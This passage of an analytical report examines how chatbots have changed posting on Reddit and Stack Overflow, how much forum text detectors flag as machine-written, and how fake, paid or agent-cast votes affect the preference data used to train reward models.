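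Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to those in the hobby communities. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 percent to a rise of about 14 percent, so the rise could be due to chance. But the interval excludes a fall as large as the 8.3 percent that Gao and Hahn had reported for 17 Reddit advice communities.

They then tested the method by pretending that ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates, from 2017 on, and repeating the calculation for each. Nothing was released on these placebo dates, so a sound comparison should give a result near zero.

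| Group, relative to hobby communities | Change at ChatGPT's release | Average change at the placebo dates |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% |
| Support | −1.8% | +11.0% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% |

The informational communities pass this test because their average is close to zero, but individual placebo dates gave results from −12 to +10 percent. That range makes the 3.4 percent limit look a little too tight, although the placebo periods overlap and Ibrahim and Zaki caution against reading the spread of the results as a margin of error.

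The curiosity communities show how easily a study could go wrong. Their 18 percent fall is statistically significant, and they answer exactly the kind of question a chatbot handles well. Anyone who looked only at the months around the release would probably blame ChatGPT. But these communities had been losing about 18 percent of their posts a year, relative to the hobby groups, for at least five years. Whatever was drawing people away, the release made no visible difference to the rate. (This matters for preference data in its own right, because SHP draws on r/askscience.)

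A study that compares a community only with itself a year earlier cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from a trend that was already under way. Gao and Hahn's study has this weakness. So does Burtch and colleagues' finding of no decline among programmers on Reddit, since existing growth could have hidden a loss.

Ibrahim and Zaki go further and say that drift of this kind is enough to explain why the published estimates disagree. This is convincing for Reddit but much less so for Stack Overflow, because the placebo tests used only Reddit data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with other sites over the same months, and they checked that posting on those sites had moved in step with Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release. Ibrahim and Zaki can fairly object that this comparison would still count any problem specific to Stack Overflow as an effect of ChatGPT.

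The later figures also make drift an unlikely explanation. A site that lost 18 percent of its questions every year would still have about half of them after three and a half years. In July 2026, Stack Overflow received about 1 percent as many questions as in an average month of 2022. Ibrahim and Zaki accept that the two platforms may really differ, and suggest that Stack Overflow's strict rules push people with borderline questions toward a chatbot.

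The study's main comparison ends in May 2023, when many people had yet to try ChatGPT, so a second one compares 2021–22 with 2024–25. Over that period, informational communities gained 24 percent relative to hobby communities. There are several reasons to doubt that this gain means people ask more questions on Reddit now that chatbots are widespread.

Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and in May it introduced AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Either could have changed how many people reached Reddit. The informational communities' lead over the hobby communities peaked in early 2024 and shrank during 2025. The history before ChatGPT is long enough for only one placebo run over a period of this length, and subtracting its result cuts the rise to about 13 percent. Software may also have written some of the extra posts, although Ibrahim and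 Zaki's test found only a small increase in machine-like posts relative to the hobby communities.

These numbers are still hard to reconcile with a large hidden decline. Search traffic and machine-written posts would together have had to inflate the count by about a third to make a true fall of 8.3 percent look like a rise of 24 percent.

The study counts posts, but preference pairs from Reddit come from the comments under them. The one estimate Ibrahim and Zaki cite on this point is encouraging. In it, AI Overviews raised the number of comments in affected communities by 12 percent, with no detectable change in posts.

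### Which questions are left

The few questions people still ask on Stack Overflow are harder than before. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted from late 2020 to late 2025. The model graded about 33 percent of the questions posted before ChatGPT's release as basic, compared with about 7 percent of those posted three years after it. The share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent.

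The grades are somewhat unreliable. The team checked the model against 124 questions on which four human annotators agreed, but the annotators had disagreed on another 200. A second measure, which counts the branches and loops in the code that people post with their questions, changed in the same direction but by much less, rising to about 5 percent above its earlier trend across 13 languages.

The basic questions disappeared mainly from subjects with a large archive of earlier questions, where a chatbot would have had plenty of training data. The share of advanced questions rose in both well-covered and obscure subjects.

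Advanced questions make up a larger share because their number has fallen more slowly than that of easy ones. If the Python figures hold for the whole site, people asked about 17,000 advanced questions on Stack Overflow in an average month of 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025.

Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University analysed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023, looking at novelty rather than difficulty. Users tag each question with the languages and tools involved, and Sharma and Li called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions with familiar combinations fell by 13.4 percent, or about 10,700 a month, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Novel ones rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,700 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made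 up 40.9 percent of the total.

An unusual combination of tags doesn't guarantee an interesting problem, since someone may be using two unrelated tools. The rise also occurred in 2023 and can't have lasted, because the whole site received fewer questions in July 2026 than the monthly increase in novel questions that Sharma and Li had measured.

The people who answer have changed as well. Kim and colleagues grouped users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release by their main activity. Those who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers after the release. Those who had mainly asked questions appeared to answer more, which Kim and colleagues describe as a shift from consuming knowledge to producing it.

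Their own breakdown suggests a less hopeful explanation. Of these habitual askers, 7,308 answered at least one question in the year before ChatGPT and only 3,413 in the year after. The average rose largely because those who had answered least stopped answering. The people who posed the questions also became less likely to accept answers from habitual askers and more likely to accept answers from regular answerers. Some of the askers may have been pasting in a chatbot's replies, but acceptance would also shift this way if people had come to trust established answerers more.

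### What this means for new preference pairs

Stack Overflow received 1,442 new questions in July 2026. Even if each eventually produced one usable pair, which is probably generous given how many posts get only one reply, the site would need about 22 years at that rate to produce as many pairs as SHP holds. Skywork's annotators could label twice as many pairs in a week as the site would supply in a month. The monthly counts leave out any new answers and votes on the 24 million older questions, but new questions no longer supply pairs in useful numbers.

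The pairs that still come in could be more useful than average, partly because some concern software too new for the archive to cover. Forum votes also helped Wang and colleagues' reward models most on tests with a planted error, and errors are hardest to spot in difficult answers. But few readers can judge answers to difficult questions, so vote totals will tend to stay low, and a single vote can decide which answer counts as preferred.

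Beginners' questions are disappearing fastest, so we are losing a public record of how people like to have simple things explained. Beginners presumably now ask chatbots instead, where nobody else sees the answers or votes on them. New votes from Stack Overflow will therefore reflect the tastes of specialists more than those of ordinary chatbot users. The archive partly makes up for this because it holds millions of older basic questions, and explanations go out of date more slowly than code.

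Developers who want many new pairs are left mostly with Reddit, whose votes were much less useful than Stack Exchange's in Wang and colleagues' trial.

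## How much of what is posted is machine-written?

A forum's post count doesn't show how many of the posts people wrote. On Reddit, the count could hold steady while people post less, if software makes up the difference. Few people disclose that a chatbot wrote their post, so researchers rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a text is machine-written. "Machine-written" covers both text that a language model generated and text that it substantially rewrote for a person, and studies differ in which they count. Detectors also make mistakes, so the share of posts they flag can be far from the share that machines wrote.

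### From flagged posts to machine-written posts

A detector wrongly flags some human text, and the share of human text it flags is its false-positive rate. It also misses some machine-written text, and the share it catches is its detection rate. The flagged posts are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

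true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 4 percent of posts, has a false-positive rate of 1.7 percent and catches 90 percent of machine-written posts. The true share of machine-written posts is then (0.04 − 0.017) / (0.90 − 0.017), or about 2.6 percent. Out of 1,000 posts, language models wrote about 26. The detector catches 23 of those and also flags 17 posts that people wrote, so about four in ten of its flags are wrong.

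When machine-written posts are rare, the estimate of their share depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate. If that rate were 1 percent instead of 1.7 in this example, the true share would be 3.4 percent. The detection rate would have to fall from 90 to 70 percent to have the same effect. On a forum where the detector flags 40 percent of posts, the same change in the false-positive rate would barely change the estimate.

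Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on text from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people wrote. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires machine-written samples that resemble what people really post, and nobody knows which models and instructions they use. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, avoided this problem by correcting only for false positives. They set a commercial detector, GPTZero, to flag about 1 percent of older English articles. It flagged 5.36 percent of articles created in August 2024, so they subtracted the 1 percent and estimated that at least 4.36 percent were machine-written. This is a lower bound because no detector catches all machine-written text.

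### Reddit and Quora up to 2024

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of forums. It covers about 982,000 Reddit comments, 245,000 Quora answers and 1.17 million articles from the blogging site Medium, all at least 150 characters long. The researchers trained a detector on human text and on the output of 12 language models. That output included both text written from scratch and human posts that a model had polished, so their figures cover both.

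The flagged shares are as published, without correction. The last column below corrects them, assuming the detector catches 90 percent of machine-written text.

| Platform | Flagged, early 2022 | Flagged, latest | False-positive rate | Corrected latest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% | 0.8% |
| Quora answers | 2.06% | 19.79% (autumn 2024) | 1.36% | 21% |
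| Medium articles | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% | 40% |

The correction barely changes the figures for Quora and Medium, but it removes about two-thirds of Reddit's, which may be too much. In the months before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged only about 1.3 percent of Reddit comments. That is less than its supposed false-positive rate, so the formula would give a negative share for those months. With 1.3 percent as the false-positive rate, the corrected share for July 2024 is also 1.3 percent. Either way, the result is at most about half of the 2.5 percent that other researchers cite from this study.

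The assumed detection rate could be too high. The detector was about 98 percent accurate on Reddit texts in the team's own benchmark, but the team had generated the machine-written texts with a handful of fixed instructions. If the detector caught only half of the machine-written text that people actually post, the machine-written share would be about 2.4 percent.

On Quora, by contrast, the share of answers flagged as written or polished by a language model rose from under 3 percent in November 2022 to 15 percent the next month. It peaked at 39 percent in August 2023, then fell to about one in five. Sun and colleagues suggest that people tried Poe, a chatbot service that Quora launched, and then lost interest, but they have no usage data to support this.

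Reddit's average also hides large differences between communities. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024 using the public detector Fast-DetectGPT. To be cautious, they counted a text as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99 percent or more. They also excluded texts shorter than 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which left 9 million of the 38 million comments collected.

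The study reports monthly figures for each community but no overall share. The highest was 8.5 percent on r/teenagers in February 2023. r/malefashionadvice reached 7.7 percent and r/askscience 6.3 percent that July, but r/politics never exceeded 1.3 percent. Subreddits about suicide and mental health had very little machine-written text. The researchers think people go to political forums to express their own views, whereas science questions are easy to paste into a chatbot. This is a concern for preference data because r/askscience is one of SHP's sources.

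These are peaks, so a typical month would be lower. The r/teenagers figure is also doubtful. The detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT came out. The researchers read some of them, found repetitive text without punctuation, and attributed it to older text generators. It seems at least as likely that teenagers wrote it and the detector was wrong, since Fast-DetectGPT flags predictable text and repetition is very predictable.

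About 2 percent of active users wrote all the flagged comments, which usually made up between 10 and 40 percent of what each of them posted. A developer who dropped these accounts would therefore also lose a good deal of human writing.

Lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubled the estimate. La Cava and colleagues take this as a sign that the true share is higher than their figures. They may well be right, but a lower threshold also lets in more false positives, which they don't correct for. The doubling mainly shows how much an estimate can depend on the threshold.

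Brooks and colleagues found a similarly low rate in a smaller check of political discussions. GPTZero rated fewer than 1 percent of 3,000 Reddit comments from 2024, each at least 100 words long, as probably machine-written. They note that the rate may be low because there are few such comments, because moderators removed them, or because detectors are bad at recognizing them.

### Comparing communities without labelling posts

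Ibrahim and Zaki wanted to know whether machine-written posts could be hiding a fall in human posts on Reddit. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on 274,411 posts and calculated each community's average score for 2021–22 and for 2024–25, then compared the change in the informational communities with the change in the hobby communities. They avoided false positives by not labelling individual posts. If the detector consistently scores some writers too high, the error is the same in both periods and cancels out.

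Four language models wrote posts to match the titles of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT, which made it possible to convert scores into shares of machine-written posts. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.48 points higher on average than the human posts. The average score in informational communities rose by 0.053 points relative to hobby communities, and 0.053 / 2.48 is about 2.1 percent. Posts by GLM-5.2, the hardest model to detect, scored only 1.56 points higher than the human posts, which gives 3.4 percent. The share of machine-written posts therefore rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities.

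This figure doesn't measure the share of Reddit's posts that is machine-written. It would be the same if the share had risen from zero to 1 percent in hobby communities and 3 or 4 percent in informational ones, or to 20 percent and 22 or 23 percent. The share can't be worked out from the average scores either, because they fell in both groups, by 0.102 points in informational communities and 0.155 in hobby communities. The share of machine-written posts can't have fallen from almost zero, so some other change in Reddit's posts must have lowered the scores by more than the difference the researchers were trying to measure. They found that longer posts didn't explain the difference between the groups.

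The comparison limits how much human posting could have fallen unnoticed. To hide the 8.3 percent decline that Gao and Hahn reported, the machine-written share of posts would have had to rise by 5.1 points relative to hobby communities. All the central estimates are lower than that. But if most people used models as hard to detect as GLM-5.2, the confidence interval would reach 6.5 points, so a hidden decline of that size is unlikely but possible.

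Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the test on 223,775 comments, which matter more for preference data. Fast-DetectGPT had separated machine-written posts from human ones with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on which model wrote them. On comments, its AUROC fell to 0.79 for GPT-4o and to between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other three models, where 0.5 is chance. They therefore added a second detector, Binoculars, which reached 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.70 for GLM-5.2.

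Binoculars detected no extra rise in machine-written text in informational communities relative to hobby communities. The estimated relative change was −0.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.0 to +2.2. Fast-DetectGPT gave a fall of 5.7 points, but that estimate is hard to trust because the detector recognizes machine-written comments poorly. The Binoculars result is encouraging, but it covers only models whose text Binoculars can recognize. If people in informational communities mostly pasted in answers from DeepSeek, the test could have missed it.

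### The open web in 2026

Most of this evidence on forums ends in 2024 or 2025, and machine-written text has spread quickly since then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that about 24 percent of pages with at least 500 characters of text in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share was 32.8 percent among English-only pages. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

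They used a more elaborate version of the correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. Their main detector was Open Pangram, a free model from the detection company Pangram. They set it to flag 1 percent of the human-written English text in a benchmark. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of those only in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. A detector tested only on benchmarks may therefore wrongly flag much more human writing on a forum than expected. A false-positive rate of 4.5 percent would be higher than the total share of Reddit comments that Sun and colleagues' detector flagged.

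Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) uses the same archive and detector but reports a much lower figure. The detector flagged 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI. Pew didn't correct this figure for the detector's errors. The detector flagged about 1 percent of Pew's .com pages in January 2021, which is a reasonable estimate of its false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues put its detection rate at 72.5 percent for fully generated English text. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10 percent to about 12.6 percent, still far below 32.8 percent.

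Pew probably applied a stricter standard. Its detector flagged far fewer old pages than Visokay and colleagues' did, and a setting that gives fewer false positives usually misses more machine-written text. For the two estimates to agree, Pew's detector would have to catch only about 28 percent of machine-written pages. That may be possible if many of those pages contain only a little AI editing. Still, the true share for English pages is less certain than either estimate suggests.

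Neither figure is directly comparable to those from the forum studies, because a snapshot of the web includes many pages from before ChatGPT, while the forum studies count posts in the month they appeared. When Pew Research Center counted only pages published since ChatGPT's release, over a third were flagged. New web pages are therefore much more often machine-written than Reddit comments were in 2024.

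The web's average is a poor guide to forums, because machine-written text is much more common on some kinds of site than on others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5 percent of pages on .com addresses contain it, compared with about 6 percent on .edu and .gov addresses. They also found less of it on the sites that other important sites link to most (11.6 percent) than on the least connected ones (27.5 percent), which include many small businesses and personal sites. A dog-walking service that needs text for its homepage has more reason to use a chatbot than someone arguing on Reddit does.

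### Why some figures for Reddit are higher

The most recent data on Reddit comes from Pangram itself. In April 2026 the company released a browser extension that scores social media posts as people scroll past them. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, users who agreed to share their results supplied 1,002,627 unique posts of at least 50 words from five platforms.

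The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports results for April to June. On Reddit, 3 percent of texts of 50 to 250 words and 13 percent of longer texts were fully AI-generated. On LinkedIn, the figures were 30 and 41 percent. Replies on Reddit were 98 percent human-written, so most of the machine-written text was in posts that start threads.

Pangram sells AI detection and benefits when people worry about machine-written text. It also used to advertise with 404 Media, one of the outlets that covered the results, which disclosed this in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. But some independent evidence suggests that Pangram's commercial detector rarely flags human writing. The company claims a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version of the detector on 20,100 web pages from before 2022,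 and it flagged two, almost exactly the claimed rate. If the detector performs similarly on Reddit, false positives can't explain the 3 and 13 percent.

The sample is a bigger problem because it covers only what volunteers read, which gives popular posts more chances to appear. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, since people who install an AI detector are likely to avoid AI-generated posts. That seems reasonable, but the volunteers may also read different subreddits from other users, and La Cava and colleagues' results show how much the choice of subreddit matters.

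The Reddit percentages also leave out posts that people wrote with some help from AI, which can be a large category. Pangram found that about a quarter of long articles on X were fully AI-generated and another 23 percent were AI-assisted.

*Reddit highlights human content as AI posts rise on platform* gives a higher estimate for Reddit as a whole, with AI-generated posts making up about 15 percent of content in 2025, up from 13 percent in 2024. It attributes the estimate to "a 2025 study". Without the original study, we can't tell how long the posts were, what counted as AI-generated or who produced the estimate. Fifteen percent would be plausible for long posts that start a thread, given Pangram's 13 percent, but it is implausible for all of Reddit's content because most of that is comments. La Cava and colleagues collected about nine comments for every post.

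Some counts are high because they define AI-written posts broadly. *AI Use in Reddit Citations*, by the marketing agency Siege Media, used Pangram's detector on 802 Reddit posts that AI search tools cite. Its "Highly Likely AI" category includes posts that the detector rated only as possibly AI-generated. The sample is also unusual, because companies that want chatbots to recommend their products have a strong reason to write posts that these tools will cite.

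In a Wired report summarized by TechCentral.ie, moderators and users of several subreddits complained that suspected AI posts were appearing everywhere and making people less willing to take part. Such complaints can be accurate even if the measured shares are low, because moderators see posts before removing them, while Ibrahim and Zaki excluded deleted and removed posts from their sample. But moderators usually can't confirm their suspicions, and a few obvious cases a day can make a community feel overrun.

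Reddit, unlike a detection company, gains from a low estimate, because it licenses its posts to AI developers and advertises its users as human. But the low estimates here come from university researchers, and they are low mostly because they are based on comments and on data that end earlier. The table compares the main measurements.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Minimum length | Includes AI-edited text? | Result |
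|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit comments | July 2024 | 150 characters | Yes | 2.45% flagged, about 1% corrected |
| Brooks and colleagues | Political comments on Reddit | 2024 | 100 words | No | Under 1% flagged |
| La Cava and colleagues | Comments in 51 subreddits | 2022–2024 | 250 tokens | Not separated | Peaks of 1.3% to 8.5% |
| The Decoder, on Pangram's data | Reddit posts and replies that volunteers saw | April–June 2026 | 50 words | No | 3% of shorter texts, 13% of longer ones |
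| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages | August 2026 | 500 characters | Yes | 32.8% corrected |

### From posts to preference pairs

The most useful of these numbers for preference data from Reddit is the 2 percent of replies that Pangram didn't classify as human-written. A preference pair contains two comments, so if machine-written comments were spread at random, about 4 percent of pairs (1 − 0.98²) would include at least one. On Quora, at the 2024 rate of about 20 percent, the share would be 36 percent (1 − 0.8²).

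Real pairs aren't random, because dataset builders choose particular subreddits and require minimum scores, and machine-written comments probably cluster in certain threads. Very short comments may also be machine-written less often than these figures suggest, since few people need a chatbot to write a single sentence. Still, 4 percent is a sensible starting estimate for ordinary Reddit comments in mid-2026. The estimate for Quora is much less reliable because it uses data from 2024, when the share was still changing quickly.

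None of these studies measures Stack Exchange, the best source of forum votes, separately. Its answers resemble Quora's in form, since both sites ask for a self-contained explanation that a chatbot can easily produce, but its moderation is much stricter. Its share of machine-written answers could therefore be close to Reddit's or close to Quora's. Rather than guess, a developer could measure a detector's false-positive rate, topic by topic, on the millions of Stack Exchange answers from before ChatGPT, and then run the detector on newer answers.

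## Who or what is casting the votes?

Researchers can estimate how much of a forum is machine-written by running detectors on its text. They can't check votes this way because votes contain no text, and only the company that runs the forum can see which accounts voted and when. Most of the evidence on fake votes therefore comes from these companies, which have a commercial interest in making the problem look small.

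A vote can fail to record a person's own judgement in four ways:

- Software votes through fake accounts. Nobody decides on the individual votes, so these are machine votes.
- People vote for money. A person clicks, but whoever pays has chosen the answer.
- An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on its own, votes through its owner's account. The account is genuine, but if the owner leaves the choice to the agent, this is a machine vote too.
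- A person asks a chatbot which answer is right and then votes. This is an AI-assisted vote. The person still decides, and the vote may be a perfectly good one.

### The votes Reddit revokes

Reddit revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, Chen (2026) reported in July in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave the same figure in June, according to PPC Land. Reddit uses "inauthentic" for votes that it treats as manipulation. These may include votes that people cast for money, so the figure is not a count of votes by software.

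Reddit also blocks 23 million views of spam a day. The number of spam posts is much smaller, because one post can have many views. Reddit's systems caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). If both figures describe the same spam, each item would account for an average of about 900 blocked views.

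To express 2 million votes as a share, we would need to know how many votes people cast on Reddit, and the available totals are old. Knight (2022), in *Reddit's recap celebrates the most popular posts of 2022*, reports more than 24 billion upvotes between 1 January and 20 November 2022, or about 74 million a day. The trade magazine B&T (2021) reports nearly 46 billion by 9 November 2021, or about 147 million a day. Comments rose by 7 percent between those two years, so people probably didn't vote half as often, and Reddit may have changed how it counts votes.

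Two million revoked votes is 2.7 percent of the lower daily figure and 1.4 percent of the higher one. Both totals are at least four years old and leave out downvotes, so neither percentage is an estimate for 2026. But unless voting on Reddit has collapsed since 2022, the votes Reddit revokes are a small part of the total.

The fake votes Reddit misses matter more for preference data than the ones it revokes, because they stay in the totals. The number of revoked votes is a poor guide to how many it misses, since that number could rise either because cheating has increased or because Reddit has become better at catching it. The Star reports that Reddit attributes its growing spam count to better detection. Social Media Today instead took the company's figures as a sign of a significant increase in inauthentic activity.

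Reddit also announced that its users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20 percent, but news outlets disagree about the period of comparison. The Star and Social Media Today report a fall compared with a year earlier, while Chen reports one compared with the previous three months, which would be much faster progress. Either way, the figure is about posts that people saw, and Reddit can measure exposure only to spam it eventually recognizes.

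Fake accounts exist in large numbers. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to PPC Land. Votes cast by software can also go unnoticed for a long time. Well before chatbots, researchers at the security firm Thinkst used fake accounts to manipulate votes on r/worldnews, which then had about 6 million subscribers, and on r/netsec. Vice reported their apology the following year and noted that the community might never have learned the details without it.

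### Why marketers want votes

Marketers have a new reason to manipulate Reddit, because chatbots repeat what they find there. The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI* describes how a company can plant a recommendation for its own product, disguised as a customer's opinion, and hope that ChatGPT or Google's Gemini will pass it on as genuine advice. Huffman confirmed in June 2025 that companies were doing this, according to Slashdot's *To Spam AI Chatbots, Companies Spam Reddit with AI-Generated Posts*. He said people used to seek popularity on Reddit to appear in search engines, and now they also do it to appear in language models' answers.

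People who plant comments can buy upvotes to make them more visible. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for about $0.02 each in November 2026. At that price, 30 fake votes cost 60 cents, and each costs at most a fifth of what Skywork paid its annotators for an honest judgement.

We can't tell from an advertised price how many votes people buy, how many of those Reddit later revokes, or whether people or programs cast them. Sellers promise votes from real accounts, but a program can operate a real account. The trade is older than ChatGPT. Novaknown recounts that in 2017 the Forbes journalist Jay McGregor paid an agency $200 to promote a fake story on Reddit.

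Whether a paid person or a program cast a vote makes little difference to a reward model, because either way the vote records what whoever bought it wanted. The distinction matters a good deal for defending against bought votes, because a check that a human is present would stop the program but not the paid person.

Marketers presumably want their products mentioned and don't care about reward models, so any damage to preference data is a side effect. Fake votes should therefore be much more common in threads about which mattress to buy than in fiction threads on r/WritingPrompts. A developer who left out product recommendations might avoid much of the problem, but not all of it, since accounts that vote for hire may also vote elsewhere to look normal.

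### What happened to Digg

Digg shows how badly fake votes can hurt a small site. It was once among the most popular sites for sharing and voting on links. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand back in 2025 and opened a test version of a new site on 14 January 2026. The new site closed about two months later, as TechSpot (2026) reported, and the company laid off much of its staff.

Justin Mezzell, Digg's chief executive, blamed an "unprecedented" number of bots. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, he wrote that spammers noticed the new site at once because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. He said the company saw sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts within hours. Digg tried several defences, but none was enough. According to The Daily Dot, Mezzell wrote that a site loses its foundation when nobody can trust that its votes and comments are real.

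Mezzell's account of the bots calls for some caution, because a company that has just laid people off has a reason to stress causes outside its control. He also said that Digg hadn't found the right fit between its product and its market. But a site built on voting has little to gain from saying its votes were unreliable, so his account is fairly believable. It is still a manager's judgement, and it gives no figure for the fake votes.

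A new site is especially vulnerable to fake votes because it has few real voters. A thousand fake votes a day would have little effect among the tens of millions on Reddit, but could decide most of the rankings on a site with a few thousand users. An old forum that is losing people has the same problem. If the number of real voters on Stack Overflow has fallen along with the number of questions, even a small, constant number of fake votes would make up a growing share of the total.

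### How agents vote among themselves

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026, admits only AI agents. People run most of these agents for other purposes, such as managing their email or writing code, and the agents post, comment and vote on the side. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, a study from February 2026, reproduces a homepage that listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. The study also describes a points system much like Reddit's, so the site offers a rare look at voting when no people are supposed to be taking part.

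The agents write a great deal and vote very little. *Form Without Function* (2026) counted their votes:

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes in total | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Downvotes in total | 19,340 | 1,084 |

The most popular post had 7,858 upvotes, while the typical post had none. Comments matter more for preference pairs. If 97.3 percent of comments have no upvotes, two comments picked at random will both have none about 95 percent of the time (0.973²), so only about one pair in twenty could show a preference.

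Downvotes are almost absent. *Form Without Function* reports 0.6 downvotes for every 100 upvotes on posts, whereas downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of votes on Reddit. Without downvotes, a wrong answer and an answer that no agent noticed both end up at zero.

The study concludes that votes on Moltbook don't reflect the quality of the content. That may be true, but these counts alone can't establish it, because they show only that votes are scarce and nearly always positive. Posts on Stack Overflow, where people cast the votes, also averaged less than one upvote in their first five weeks. A better test would be to compare the agents' votes with independent ratings of the same comments.

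The agents' owners may also contribute to the voting pattern. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on Moltbook in which researchers instructed each agent to fetch the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested it, and upvote everything it "genuinely" found interesting. The voting instruction mentions only upvotes. If many owners write similar instructions, we would expect very few downvotes, whatever the underlying models are like.

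An agent of this kind could also vote on Reddit or Stack Exchange through its owner's account. Neither Reddit's figures nor the Moltbook studies count such votes, so they don't show how common this is. The votes would be hard to spot, since the account has a real owner and perhaps years of ordinary activity, and the votes needn't favour any product.

How useful such a vote is depends on what the agent's owner asked for. If the owner told the agent to upvote answers that solved a problem they were working on together, the vote usefully records that an answer worked. An agent told to upvote whatever it finds interesting adds only the language model's preferences, which a developer can get much more easily by asking the model directly.

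### People who ask a chatbot first

AI-assisted votes are even harder to observe, because the person uses the AI before clicking. Reddit receives an ordinary vote from a real person and has no obvious reason to revoke it. The figures from Reddit, Digg and Moltbook can't be used to estimate how many people vote this way. The practice seems most likely where readers can't easily judge the answers themselves, as with advanced programming questions.

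Votes cast after consulting a chatbot aren't necessarily worse than others. Voters have long checked answers by running the code or looking up a fact, and asking a chatbot can serve the same purpose. Someone who would have upvoted a confident but wrong answer may upvote the right one instead.

AI use becomes a problem when voters copy a chatbot's verdict, particularly on matters of taste. In Skywork's comparison, language models matched carefully verified labels less often than people did, and the gap was wider on subjective questions. Voters who copied those models would have moved further from considered human judgement, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

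Copying also makes votes less independent. When ten people judge an answer separately, some of their mistakes cancel out. If all ten copy the same chatbot's judgment, they repeat its mistakes, and the vote total looks like strong agreement.

### Why one early vote matters

A few fake votes can have a large effect because real voters see the score and tend to follow it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this in *Social influence bias* (Science, 2013), an experiment on an unnamed news site that worked much like Reddit. Over five months, according to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, giving some an early upvote and others an early downvote. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been equally good on average, so any later difference must have come from that first vote.

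The early upvote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised the final rating by 25 percent on average, according to the abstract that The Living Library reproduces. If 10 in 100 readers would normally have upvoted a comment, about 13 would do so after the early upvote.

Early downvotes didn't have a matching effect, because other users corrected them. Fake upvotes should therefore do more lasting harm to preference data than fake downvotes. The size of the effect depended on the topic, so the 25 percent average may not hold for a programming site or a cooking subreddit.

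The result means that Reddit's clean-up can leave part of a fake vote's effect in place. Suppose software casts the first vote on a comment, and the higher score leads real readers to add two more votes than they otherwise would have. If Reddit revokes the fake vote a day later, the two real votes remain. No filter would remove them, because they come from honest people with genuine accounts, but the comment wouldn't have received them without the fake one. How quickly Reddit revokes fake votes may therefore matter as much as how many it revokes.

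Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar experiment on Reddit by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program found the newest post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Sometimes it waited up to an hour before voting, to test whether timing mattered. Glenski and Weninger concluded that sites need countermeasures against attempts to steer what people read. Their experiment covered posts, not comments, so it supports the earlier finding only indirectly. It was also a large case of software voting, with more than 70,000 votes cast if the program ran without interruption and chose evenly among the three options.

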